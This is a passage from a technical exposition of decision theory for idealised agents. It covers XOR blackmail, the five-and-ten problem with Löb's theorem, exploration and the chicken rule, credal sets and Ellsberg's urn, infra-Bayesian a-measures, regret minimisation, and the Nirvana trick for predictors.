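| Yes | Refuse | Yes | 0.5% | $1,000,000 |
| No | Pay | Yes | 49.5% | $1,000 |
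| No | Refuse | No | 49.5% | $0 |

Conditioning on the policy "pay" keeps the first and third rows, and conditioning on "refuse" keeps the other two. After rescaling, each pair has probabilities of 1% and 99%, so the expected losses are the same as before, $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing.

Now let the letter arrive. The agent deletes the first and last rows, where there is no letter. If it then conditions on paying, only the third row survives, and rescaling makes it certain, so the agent expects to lose $1,000. If it conditions on refusing, only the second row survives. Rescaling multiplies its probability by 200 to make it certain too, and the agent expects to lose $1,000,000. It pays, because it compares a world that started at 49.5% with one that started at 0.5% as if each were a sure thing. (Conditioning on the act alone, without the letter, gives the same advice. The agent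 actually pays only in the third row, and the other three have an average loss of about $19,800.)

Without rescaling, the surviving rows contribute a loss of $495 for paying and $5,000 for refusing, so paying still looks better, though by a smaller margin. But when the agent received the letter, it also deleted the row in which it has termites, gets no letter, and would have paid if it had received one. That row contributes a loss of $5,000 to the policy of paying. If the agent still counts this loss as a fixed amount, the totals are $5,495 for paying and $5,000 for refusing, so it refuses. To stick to its original plan, then, an agent must not rescale and must also remember the value of what it deleted.

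The mistake can cost far more than $990. In Soares and Fallenstein's stock-market version, a trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the payment requested in the letter is $100 million. After conditioning on the letter, the program pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. A policy of paying has an expected cost of $100.2 million, compared with $600,000 for a policy of refusing.

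Conditioning on an act can go wrong even without a predictor. In an example from Isaacs and Levinstein, a fair coin determines whether captors will torture John. A light flashes in each of two rounds, and the captors erase his memory of each round after it ends. The light is red with probability 90% if he faces torture and 10% if he doesn't, but whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. John knows that he will choose the same way every time he sees red. If he sees red and doesn't pay, he is 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he pays, the red light may be one that he paid for, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. An evidential agent therefore pays to make its bad news less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that these figures depend on a disputed view of how to update when one doesn't know which round it is. If John instead conditions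 on his policy before the first flash, the chance of torture is 50% whatever he does, so he has no reason to pay.

### Planning over many steps

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter study agents that alternate between acting and observing, and find two ways to extend EDT to this setting. At each step, an *action-evidential* agent conditions on its history and its next act, while a *policy-evidential* agent conditions on its history and everything it plans to do from then on. The distinction makes no difference to a causal agent, which doesn't treat its acts as evidence.

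In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also has unpleasant effects. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence of the parasite. The policy-evidential agent treats this plan as evidence from the start that it is probably healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent gets no such evidence until it meets a kitten, so it goes to the doctor.

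An agent that conditions on its own policy can seem to nearly rule out rain by planning to do something silly if it rains. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it would do a handstand if it rained and a 99% chance that it would walk to work if it didn't. If it adopts the policy "handstand if it rains, walk if it doesn't" and deletes the worlds that conflict with that policy, the remaining probability is 0.5% for rain and 49.5% for dry weather. Rescaling these to add up to 100% makes the chance of rain 1%.

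Everitt and colleagues block most such plans by requiring that the policy still be best after every history. Once it is raining, a handstand is usually not the best thing to do. But this requirement also stops the agent from committing itself, so a policy-evidential agent still two-boxes in transparent Newcomb. An agent that follows the policy that was best in advance can commit itself, but it needs another way to rule out the handstand. This problem doesn't arise in the XOR table because the agent is equally likely to be a payer with or without termites, so conditioning on the policy leaves the chance of termites at 1%.

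### Acts the agent is certain not to take

All these calculations require the agent to give nonzero probability to each act or policy it considers. If it is certain that it won't two-box, deleting the one-boxing worlds leaves no probability to rescale, and the value of two-boxing is 0/0, which is undefined.

Yudkowsky and Soares handle this by having the evidential agent ignore acts of probability zero. An agent that is certain it will one-box therefore does so, because it has no alternative to consider, and the same is true of two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that suitably extreme starting beliefs can make an evidential agent do anything, whatever else it knows. Everitt and colleagues instead require the agent's model to give every act a positive probability. They accept that this makes the model wrong about the agent, whose policy is deterministic.

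Hoang also considers only agents that are uncertain of their acts, and proves that this uncertainty isn't enough to rule out bad decisions. He divides the agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that decides. A decision is *bad* if the first part expects more from some other decision. He proves that for any *n*, there is a problem with *n* options in which every such agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to making a bad decision.

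The proof uses *n* closed boxes, of which the agent may take one. A predictor knows the probability the agent assigns to taking each box. She puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/*n*. At least one box must qualify, since the probabilities add up to 1. The agent knows all this and can work out where the prize is, yet it assigns a probability of at most 1/*n* to taking that box. With two boxes, for example, an agent that is 70% sure it will take the first knows that the prize is in the second, so it is 70% sure that it will miss the prize. If it resolved to take the second box and became confident that it would, the prize would be in the first.

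Hoang concludes that an agent can do what its own beliefs recommend in some problems, but that no decision procedure does so in all of them. Soares could object that this problem isn't fair in his sense, because the prize depends on what the agent believes about its act. Even so, the theorem shows that positive probabilities alone don't make conditioning on one's act safe.

### The five-and-ten problem

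An agent that reasons by proof, without probabilities, runs into a worse problem than an undefined value. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a short program that knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets *x*, and if it takes $10, it gets *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

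Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In the argument below, P is the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search finds a proof of it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
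3. The environment pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false first part is true whatever its second part says.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this from the two pieces of code.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

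Each step is valid, and P is true in the logical sense of "if", so more thinking won't help the agent. Its only reason for ruling out the better outcome is P, which is true because the agent has ruled that outcome out.

The program may look rigged, since it takes $5 when it finds a suitable proof and $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore also consider an agent that searches for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the action with the better proven result. This agent takes the $10 because the genuine proof is very short. But if the environment computes the same payoffs in a more roundabout way, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent can find the spurious one first.

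People take the $10 without trouble, even when they know beforehand that they will. If they imagine taking the $5, they may conclude something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind. This does no harm, because they still think taking the $5 would be worse. The program's absurd belief is about taking the $10, which keeps the program from ever taking it.

### Uncertainty and exploration

A natural remedy is for the agent to be uncertain about what it will do, since even an agent that knows its code perfectly can't be sure its hardware will run it correctly. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this often doesn't stop the proof, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument for the case where it does.

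If an agent is unsure what it will choose, the conditional probabilities are defined, but they may not describe what would happen if it took a given action. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If it learned that it had picked the $1, it should infer that it had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. That doesn't tell it what would happen if it picked the $1 now. The same problem arises in the earlier cosmic-ray case, where Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that conditions on the better action would pay a lot to be reset.

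A stronger remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent actually takes each act with at least a small probability ε. This breaks the argument at step 4, because the agent sometimes takes the $10. A commenter on the web version of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) calculates that an agent that believed P and took the $10 with probability ε would expect $5 − 5ε but get $5 + 5ε, so P would be false. Over many rounds, the agent also learns from experience what each act brings.

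Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its other choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure which action it will take should take a different one. Garrabrant adds in the comments that an agent that can't be reset will eventually explore something irreversible, such as switching itself off.

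A more serious problem is that the agent learns what happens when it does something unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who won't steal. A rare, random exploratory theft may not deter her from hiring it, so exploring teaches the agent that stealing is profitable. If it stole regularly, it wouldn't get the job.

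The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent nearly always one-boxes, and the predictor, who can't foresee the agent's random explorations, bases its prediction on the agent's usual behaviour. Whenever the agent explores two-boxing, it finds box B full and gets $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than usual. It learns to two-box, and the predictor then starts leaving box B empty. Exploration allowed the agent to two-box and find box B full, which an accurate prediction would have ruled out. Garrabrant says in the comments that giving the agent a source of randomness that the rest of the world ignores amounts to giving it causal decision theory.

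He also suggests the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will do one thing does another. If the agent could prove that it takes the $5, it would take the $10, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore never proves which bill the agent takes, and given enough time the agent proves the correct payoff for each bill. Vladimir Nesov, in terms close to Soares's, says that an agent that sees a proof that it will do something it dislikes can do the opposite, which makes the situation in which it saw the proof impossible.

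The rule works only if the agent notices every proof about its own action. According to Garrabrant, it was designed for systems that prove everything that follows from what they have proved. A program that finds theorems in a random order might prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take $5". The rule would then not apply, and Löb's theorem could again lead the agent to take the $5.

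## Sets of probabilities judged by their worst case

The programs in the five-and-ten problem have a complete description of their environment and of themselves, which most agents can't have. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, explains on the podcast AXRP that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself. A world that contains the agent is therefore too complex to be one of those hypotheses. Learning theorists call this situation *non-realizable*.

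Kosoy treats Newcombian problems as a special case of environments that the agent can't fully describe. If an agent could work out exactly what its predictor will say, it could do the opposite, so it can never fully describe an environment that contains a good predictor. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning offers little help here. The agent's predictions converge to what actually happens if one of its hypotheses is exactly true, but if none is, the known guarantees require the world to settle into a fixed statistical pattern, which Kosoy thinks is unrealistic.

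### Knowing part of the world

An agent that can't describe the whole world may still know something about it. Suppose it watches an endless sequence of bits and suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0. It knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a rule too complicated for it to compute. It can represent this suspicion with the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. Together, these distributions allow every possible pattern in the odd-numbered bits.

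Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asks why a Bayesian couldn't average over the set. Kosoy answers that the average is a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. If the agent can compute that distribution, it is in effect certain that the whole sequence is simple, which may be false. If the agent keeps the whole set instead, it commits only to claims about the even bits.

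### Credal sets and Murphy

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. It is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it contains its boundary. With two outcomes, a credal set is an interval. For example, an agent may think the chance of rain is between 30% and 45%, without favouring any figure in that range.

Let f be a function that gives the agent's payoff in each outcome x. The *lower expectation* of f is its expected value under the least favourable distribution in the set C:

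E_C(f) = min over μ in C of Σ μ(x) · f(x)

A bet that pays $1 if it rains has a lower expectation of $0.30, and a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry has a lower expectation of $0.55. An agent that holds both bets gets $1 for certain, though their separate values add up to only $0.85. With a single distribution, they would add up to exactly $1. The agent has a reason to hedge because, under a credal set, a combination of bets can be worth more than the total of their separate values.

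The decision rule is to choose the policy with the highest lower expectation. Imagine an opponent called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. Murphy can't choose the outcome itself, so if the set contains only a fair coin, he can't make the coin land badly. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, and *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with the axioms that characterise it.

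If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's actual expected payoff is at least the lower expectation, because the lower expectation is the minimum over the set. This guarantee is Kosoy's main reason for using the worst case. Judging policies by their best case would not provide it.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and an agent can bet on its colour for a prize worth 1. Let β be the proportion of black balls in the urn, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The proportion of yellow balls is then 2/3 − β.

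| Bet | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | β | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − β | 1/3 |

The economist Daniel Ellsberg used this urn in 1961 to argue against the view that people always act on a single probability distribution. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if β is less than 1/3, and the second only if it is more than 1/3. An agent that judges each bet by its worst case has both preferences.

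Suppose the agent learns, before choosing between the last two bets, that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update a credal set is to condition each distribution in it separately. The chance of red becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + β), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" now pays only on black, so its worst case is 0. "Red or yellow" pays only on red, so its worst case is 1/3. The agent therefore switches its preference from "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

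If the agent had learned that the ball was yellow, both bets would have paid and it wouldn't have cared which it held. So no possible news supports its original choice. An agent that updates in this way ends up with a plan it values at 1/3, when it could have had one worth 2/3. It would give up almost a third of the prize to bind itself in advance or to avoid hearing the news, much like the evidential agent that pays for a blindfold in transparent Newcomb, although this example involves no predictor.

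Before the news, Murphy can't hurt an agent that bets on "black or yellow", because every black ball he removes is replaced by a yellow one, which pays just as well. The trouble arises after the news, when the agent stops counting yellow balls and Murphy can choose an urn with no black ones. In general, Kosoy says in AXRP, the best plan in advance often hedges between several branches, and an agent that forgets the other branches after an observation no longer sees a reason to hedge.

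### Keeping the value of the excluded branches

In XOR blackmail, an agent could keep to its original plan by leaving the surviving probabilities unscaled and remembering the value of the worlds it had deleted. Infra-Bayesian decision theory does both with an *a-measure*, a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a number that scales it, and b is a fixed amount of value that the agent has already settled. Neither λ nor b can be negative. An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. The agent judges a set B of a-measures by its worst member, as before:

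E_B(f) = min over (λμ, b) in B of [λ · Σ μ(x) · f(x) + b]

Suppose the agent learns that the outcome lies in some set L. To update, it also needs to know g(x), the payoff it would have received in each outcome x outside L. It then does the following to every a-measure in B.

1. It deletes the part of λμ that lies outside L and leaves the rest as it is.
2. It adds to b the value it expected from the deleted part, which is the sum of λμ(x) · g(x) over all x outside L.

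In the urn, each a-measure starts with 1/3 on red, β on black, 2/3 − β on yellow, and b = 0. When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it deletes the yellow part and raises b to 2/3 − β, because both bets pay 1 on yellow. The value of "black or yellow" is now β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3, whatever β is. The value of "red or yellow" is 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which is 1/3 in the worst case. These values are the same as before the agent learned that the ball isn't yellow, so the preference no longer reverses.

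In general, after the update, the value of any f defined on L is the value the agent would have given beforehand to a plan that pays f inside L and g outside it. If two plans differ only inside L, the agent ranks them the same way before and after the update, a property called *dynamic consistency*.

Its drawback is that the update depends on what the agent would have received in the branch it has ruled out. Consider a second pair of bets, one on red alone and one on black alone, so that neither pays on yellow. Now b stays at 0 after the news, the worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and the agent bets on red. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, both pairs offer the same choice between a prize on red and a prize on black, but the agent takes black if yellow would have paid and red if it wouldn't.

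Anyone who agrees with Schwarz that a blackmailed agent should ignore the worlds without blackmail will presumably object to this too. Kosoy replies to such doubts that one could ask a Bayesian the same thing, since if prior probabilities are subjective, it isn't obvious why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. She finds it useful to ask what a past self would enforce if it could, particularly for learning algorithms, which designers judge by how well they perform under the prior. This gives designers a good reason to want dynamic consistency, but it is less clear that it gives the agent at the urn a reason to care about yellow balls.

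### Normalisation and Bayes' rule

A probability distribution has a total of 1, and sets of a-measures have a corresponding condition. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, a set B is *normalised* if

E_B(0) = 0 and E_B(1) = 1

where 0 and 1 stand for payoffs that are the same in every outcome. To normalise a set after an update, the agent subtracts E_B(0) from every b, and then divides every λ and every b by E_B(1) − E_B(0), using the values from before the subtraction. Since all members of the set get the same shift and the same factor, the ranking of policies stays as it was. Updating each distribution separately does harm because each one gets a factor of its own. In the urn with bets that pay on yellow, the set is still normalised after the news, so the agent has nothing to adjust.

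With only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent knows that there are 30 balls of each colour. After the news, it has 1/3 on red, 1/3 on black and b = 1/3, so a payoff of 0 is worth 1/3 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. The agent subtracts 1/3 from b and divides everything by 2/3, which leaves probabilities of 1/2 for red and 1/2 for black, with b = 0. It would have got the same result if yellow had paid nothing, because the subtraction removes whatever the excluded branch contributed. The excluded branch matters only when Murphy has a choice of distributions.

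Normalisation fails if E_B(0) equals E_B(1). The agent's worst-case expected value is then the same whatever it does. This corresponds to conditioning on an event of probability zero.

An *infradistribution* is a normalised, closed, convex set of a-measures that meets some technical conditions. One condition is that the set includes everything that could be added without changing any of its worst cases, so two sets with the same worst cases count as a single hypothesis. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, infradistributions generalise credal sets, which generalise probability distributions. Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition that starts from expected values instead of sets. A probability distribution gives every payoff function a value, and the value of an average of two functions is the average of their values. With an infradistribution, the value of the average may be higher than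 the average of the values, as it was for the two bets on rain.

Infradistributions also allow kinds of caution that credal sets don't. If utility is linear in money, an agent that uses a credal set and can bet at fixed odds does best to stake everything or nothing. Kosoy gives an example in which an agent using an infradistribution has $0.50 and can bet at even odds on a bit. The agent's set contains one a-measure with λ = 3, under which the bit is certain to be 0, and one with λ = 1, under which it is certain to be 1. If the agent stakes s on 1, the values under these a-measures are 3 × (0.50 − s) and 0.50 + s. The smaller value is greatest at s = $0.25, where both are $0.75, so the agent stakes half its money.

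A credal set amounts to the claim that the true distribution is in it, but a set with a λ of 3 has no interpretation as simple. Kosoy suggests reading it as a fuzzy property that distributions have to different degrees, with a guaranteed payoff that depends on the true distribution.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that plans for the worst case seems likely to miss many good outcomes. A person could die of a stroke in the next few seconds, but sensible people don't plan their day around that. If the agent doesn't understand how some particle behaves, it might assume the particle will behave in the most harmful way possible and take absurd precautions against it.

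Kosoy replies that the agent doesn't put everything it is unsure of into one set. As she explains in AXRP, it has many hypotheses, each of them a set, and an ordinary prior over these hypotheses. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages:

E(f) = Σ ζᵢ · Eᵢ(f)

where ζᵢ is the prior probability of hypothesis i. Murphy still picks the worst distribution in each set, but he has no control over the weights.

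Suppose an agent can spend the day working or saying goodbye to its friends. On an ordinary day, working is worth 1 and saying goodbye is worth 0.6. If a meteor is about to strike, working is worth 0 and saying goodbye is worth 0.1. If the agent puts both possibilities into one credal set, the worst case is 0 for working and 0.1 for saying goodbye, so it says goodbye every day. If it treats them as separate hypotheses and gives the meteor a 5% probability, working is worth 0.95 and saying goodbye is worth 0.575. It works unless it thinks the meteor is more than 80% likely. If the meteor would make every action equally bad, that hypothesis adds the same amount to every policy's value and doesn't affect the choice.

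The reply is convincing for strokes and meteors, because an agent can give those a probability. But the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which uncertainties go into the prior and which go into the sets. If its hypotheses leave too much open, it will be as timid as the objection predicts, and the decision rule doesn't specify what to leave open. Kosoy's guideline is that the agent should assume the worst only about what it could never learn. For instance, if some bits come from another agent that slightly favours 1, one hypothesis can leave those bits entirely open while another includes the bias. The agent can then place an occasional small bet on 1 and stop if it keeps losing.

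### Minimising regret instead

Halpern and Leung also reject separate updating, but their reason is that it can prevent an agent from learning. In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, exactly one cupcake is broken, and if they are fifteen feet high, exactly ten are. The client accepts one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or pay 4,999 to open the box and check before deciding.

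| Act | Payoff, one broken | Payoff, ten broken | Regret, one broken | Regret, ten broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

In this table, an act's *regret* is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff available in the same state. (In learning theory, the comparison is with the best policy for the same hypothesis.) If the robot gives each height a probability of 50%, checking has the highest expected payoff, by a margin of 1, but it is no longer best if the robot raises either probability to 51%. Halpern and Leung take this as a sign that having no idea about the height is different from finding both heights equally likely. The robot should go back if it judges acts by their worst-case payoff, but it should check if it judges them by their worst-case regret.

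Now a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is 90% likely if one cupcake is broken and about 35% likely if ten are, so the report favours the lower stairs. But updating each distribution separately can't take this into account, because one still assigns probability 1 to a single broken cupcake and the other still assigns probability 1 to ten. The same would be true if the first 990 were intact.

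Halpern and Leung therefore attach a weight between 0 and 1 to each distribution. After an observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the distribution gave to the observation, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. It chooses the act whose greatest weighted expected regret is smallest. After the report, the weights are 1 and about 0.39. The greatest weighted regret of continuing falls to about 3,900, while that of checking stays at 4,999 and that of going back stays at 10,000, so the robot continues. If the same distribution generates all the observations, the weights of the others eventually shrink to zero, and the agent ends up maximising expected utility. The method isn't suitable if, say, someone tosses a differently biased coin each time.

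The a-measure update records the same likelihoods in λ but leads to a different choice. Suppose the robot would have gone back after any other report, so that b = 0. The worst case of continuing improves from −10,000 to about −3,500, still worse than the 0 for going back. If the two heights are instead separate hypotheses with equal prior probability, the report raises the probability of the lower stairs to about 72%, and the robot continues. So the infra-Bayesian robot learns from the report through its prior, and Halpern and Leung wanted to do without a prior.

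They point out a drawback of their own rule. Suppose the robot gets a fourth option that pays 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and −20,000 if ten are. The worst regret of checking rises to 14,999, because the robot could now have won 20,000, while the worst regret of continuing stays at 10,000. The robot switches from checking to continuing because of an option it doesn't take. This can't happen with worst-case payoffs, because an option's worst-case payoff doesn't depend on which other options are available. When a decision has several steps, an agent's earlier choices may have closed off some of its options, which raises the question of whether to measure regret against those options too. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) therefore defines the acts an agent chooses among separately from the acts against which it measures regret.

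The worst-case payoff rule violates the *independence* axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one bet to another should still do so when a coin toss may replace either bet with the same third one. In the urn, an agent that goes by worst-case payoff prefers a bet on red, with a worst case of 1/3, to a bet on black, with a worst case of 0. If a fair coin may replace either bet with a bet on yellow, the worst cases become 1/6 for red and 1/3 for black, so the preference reverses. The regret rule satisfies independence, provided the agent makes the same replacement in every option on the menu.

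Kosoy calls minimising regret a tempting alternative, but she sees no need for a separate rule. If hypotheses may depend on the utility function, one can use the constant b to rewrite the regret rule as a worst-case payoff rule. In the original cupcake problem, the best available payoff is 10,000 if one cupcake is broken and 0 if ten are. Setting b to 0 for the first distribution and 10,000 for the second makes up the difference. The worst-case values are then 0 for continuing, 0 for going back and 5,001 for checking. Each is 10,000 minus the act's greatest regret, so the robot checks, as it would under the regret rule. Adding the fourth option would change the two constants and therefore the robot's choice. The choice still depends on unused options, but that dependence is now part of the hypothesis.

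## Rewarding the agent for proving a prediction wrong

The hypotheses in the last section can't yet describe a predictor. In learning theory, an *environment* gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. These probabilities can depend on what the agent has done, but not on what it would do in some other situation, which is what a predictor responds to.

Kosoy and Appel get around this by using Murphy, who sees the agent's policy before he picks an environment. Each environment has a fixed prediction built into it, and the *Nirvana trick* always gives Murphy a reason to pick the one whose prediction is correct. The prediction then varies with the agent's policy, although no environment takes that policy as an input.

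### How the trick works

The trick turns a policy-dependent rule e(π, h, a) into a set of ordinary environments. The rule gives the probability of each possible next observation when the agent's policy is π, the history so far is h, and the agent has just taken action a.

1. For each possible policy π′, make a copy of the rule with π′ written in where the agent's policy would go. The predictor in this copy behaves as if the agent followed π′, whatever the agent's real policy is.
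2. Add a new observation called Nirvana, which ends the history and brings the greatest possible reward. In each copy, an agent that takes any action other than the one π′ prescribes goes to Nirvana immediately.
3. Put all the copies into one set, and let Murphy choose from it once he has seen the agent's real policy π.

The agent then picks its policy by the usual worst-case rule. If e_π′ is the copy with π′ written in, it chooses the π that achieves

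max over π of min over π′ of E(U; π, e_π′)

Suppose for now that Nirvana's reward is infinite. Any chance of reaching it makes the agent's expected utility infinite, so Murphy avoids every copy in which the agent might act against the written-in policy. The copy with π′ = π is always safe for him, because an agent that follows π never acts against π. If the agent's behaviour has some chance of exposing each false prediction, that copy is the only safe one.

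The agent never reaches Nirvana, because Murphy avoids false predictions, which would send it there. This is similar to Soares's argument about contradictions.

### Newcomb's problem

The agent has two policies in Newcomb's problem, so there are two copies. Box B is full in the copy with "one-box" written in and empty in the copy with "two-box" written in. Without the Nirvana rule, the payoffs are the standard ones.

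| Agent's policy | "One-box" written in | "Two-box" written in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy leaves box B empty whatever the agent does, so the agent two-boxes. Worst-case evaluation alone gives the same answer as causal decision theory because all four combinations of policy and prediction count as possible. The Nirvana rule changes the payoffs in the two combinations where the prediction is false.

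| Agent's policy | "One-box" written in | "Two-box" written in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Now the agent one-boxes. Murphy may also mix the two copies, since the set is convex, but this doesn't help him because any mixture that includes the false copy gives the agent some chance of an infinite reward.

An evidential agent deletes the same two cells, but only if it gives each act a positive probability. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to its own policies. It looks up the worst case in each row, so the worst case is well defined even for a policy it will certainly reject.

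The trick also works with a predictor who makes mistakes. Her error rate is part of the rule e, so each copy contains it, and the agent goes to Nirvana only for acting against the policy written into the copy, not when the predictor errs. If she is right 99% of the time, box B is full with probability 99% in the "one-box" copy and 1% in the "two-box" copy. Murphy still has to choose the copy that matches the agent's policy, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, as they are for an evidential agent.

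### How large the reward must be

An infinite reward fits badly into a theory that scores outcomes from 0 to 1. The alternative is for Nirvana to give a reward of 1 in every round from then on, which makes it as good as the best ordinary outcome. The question is whether this is enough to stop Murphy from choosing an environment whose prediction the agent will prove wrong.

Suppose that, under a false prediction, the agent's behaviour exposes the falsehood with probability q. The agent gets N if it exposes the prediction and L if it doesn't. Under a true prediction, it expects V. Murphy picks whichever is worse for the agent, so he prefers the truth only if

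(1 − q)L + qN ≥ V

Solving for N gives

N ≥ L + (V − L)/q

In opaque Newcomb, the agent is certain to expose a false prediction, so q = 1 and N only has to be at least V. When q is smaller and an unexposed false prediction hurts the agent, the reward must exceed L by an amount proportional to 1/q.

The full-box version of transparent Newcomb shows how quickly this grows. Suppose the predictor errs with probability q, and the agent's policy is to one-box if box B is full and two-box if it is empty. The best false copy for Murphy has "two-box whatever you see" written in. In that copy, box B is usually empty, so the agent takes both boxes, as the copy prescribes, and gets $1,000. The agent one-boxes and goes to Nirvana only when the predictor fills the box by mistake.

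| Chance of exposure (q) | Value under the true prediction (V) | Smallest sufficient N |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,500 | $1,000,000 |
| 10% | $900,100 | $8,992,000 |
| 1% | $990,010 | $98,902,000 |
| 0.0001% | $999,999 | about $999 billion |

Suppose instead that Nirvana is worth only $1,001,000, the most that anyone can win in this problem, and that q is 1%. Murphy then chooses the false copy, and the agent's policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Always two-boxing is also worth $11,000, so the agent no longer has a reason to leave the $1,000 when it sees a full box. Of the value it assigns to one-boxing on a full box, $10,010 comes from a reward that it will never receive. A finite Nirvana reward can thus count toward a policy's value, while an infinite one does not.

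Delay weakens a finite Nirvana as well. Suppose the agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 in each round, discounted by a factor of γ per round and scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round totals 1. If the agent is certain to expose a false prediction, but only after t rounds, then γᵗ replaces q in the inequality. For example, if a true prediction brings 0.5 per round and a false one brings 0.4 per round until the agent exposes it, Murphy prefers the truth as long as γᵗ is at least 1/6. The agent must then expose a false prediction within 178 rounds if γ = 0.99, or within 1,790 rounds if γ = 0.999.

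A more patient agent can therefore do more with a finite reward. This is one reason Kosoy and Appel prefer the finite version in principle, since learning theory is mostly about how well an agent does as γ approaches 1. They also call it mathematically cleaner, and the difficulties with the infinite version show why.

- If an observation rules out a branch that contains Nirvana, the update makes the constant b infinite, so Kosoy and Appel first have to discard every a-measure for which this would happen.
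- The full theory uses measures with negative parts in intermediate steps. A negative amount of an infinite reward would be worth minus infinity, so they have to forbid negative amounts of Nirvana.
- Combining several hypotheses into a prior can break one of the conditions that hypotheses containing Nirvana must meet. The remedy is to remove Nirvana from each hypothesis, combine them, and then put it back.

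They used the infinite version anyway because they wanted to reproduce the choices of updateless decision theory in as many problems as possible. A finite reward works only if the agent has a reasonable chance of exposing a false prediction reasonably soon. An infinite reward satisfies the inequality for every q above zero, however small. (At q = 0, N drops out of the inequality and no reward helps, which is where pseudocausality comes in.)

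### Will the agent chase Nirvana?

An agent that believes surprising a predictor brings infinite reward might spend all its effort on surprising predictors. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by allowing only hypotheses in which, whatever policy the agent adopts, Murphy has at least one option that makes the probability of Nirvana exactly zero. Every policy then has a finite worst case, and the agent can't favor one policy over another by hoping for Nirvana.

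The three steps above always meet this condition if the agent's policy is deterministic, because one of the copies matches that policy. But a carelessly built set could easily violate the condition. If the "two-box" copy were missing from the Newcomb table, Murphy would have to choose the "one-box" copy, and the agent would be certain that two-boxing leads to Nirvana. It would therefore two-box and, with a good predictor, get $1,000. A single hypothesis with this mistake would ruin the whole prior, because the agent averages the worst cases of its hypotheses, and an infinite value outweighs everything else even if its hypothesis has a weight of one in a billion.

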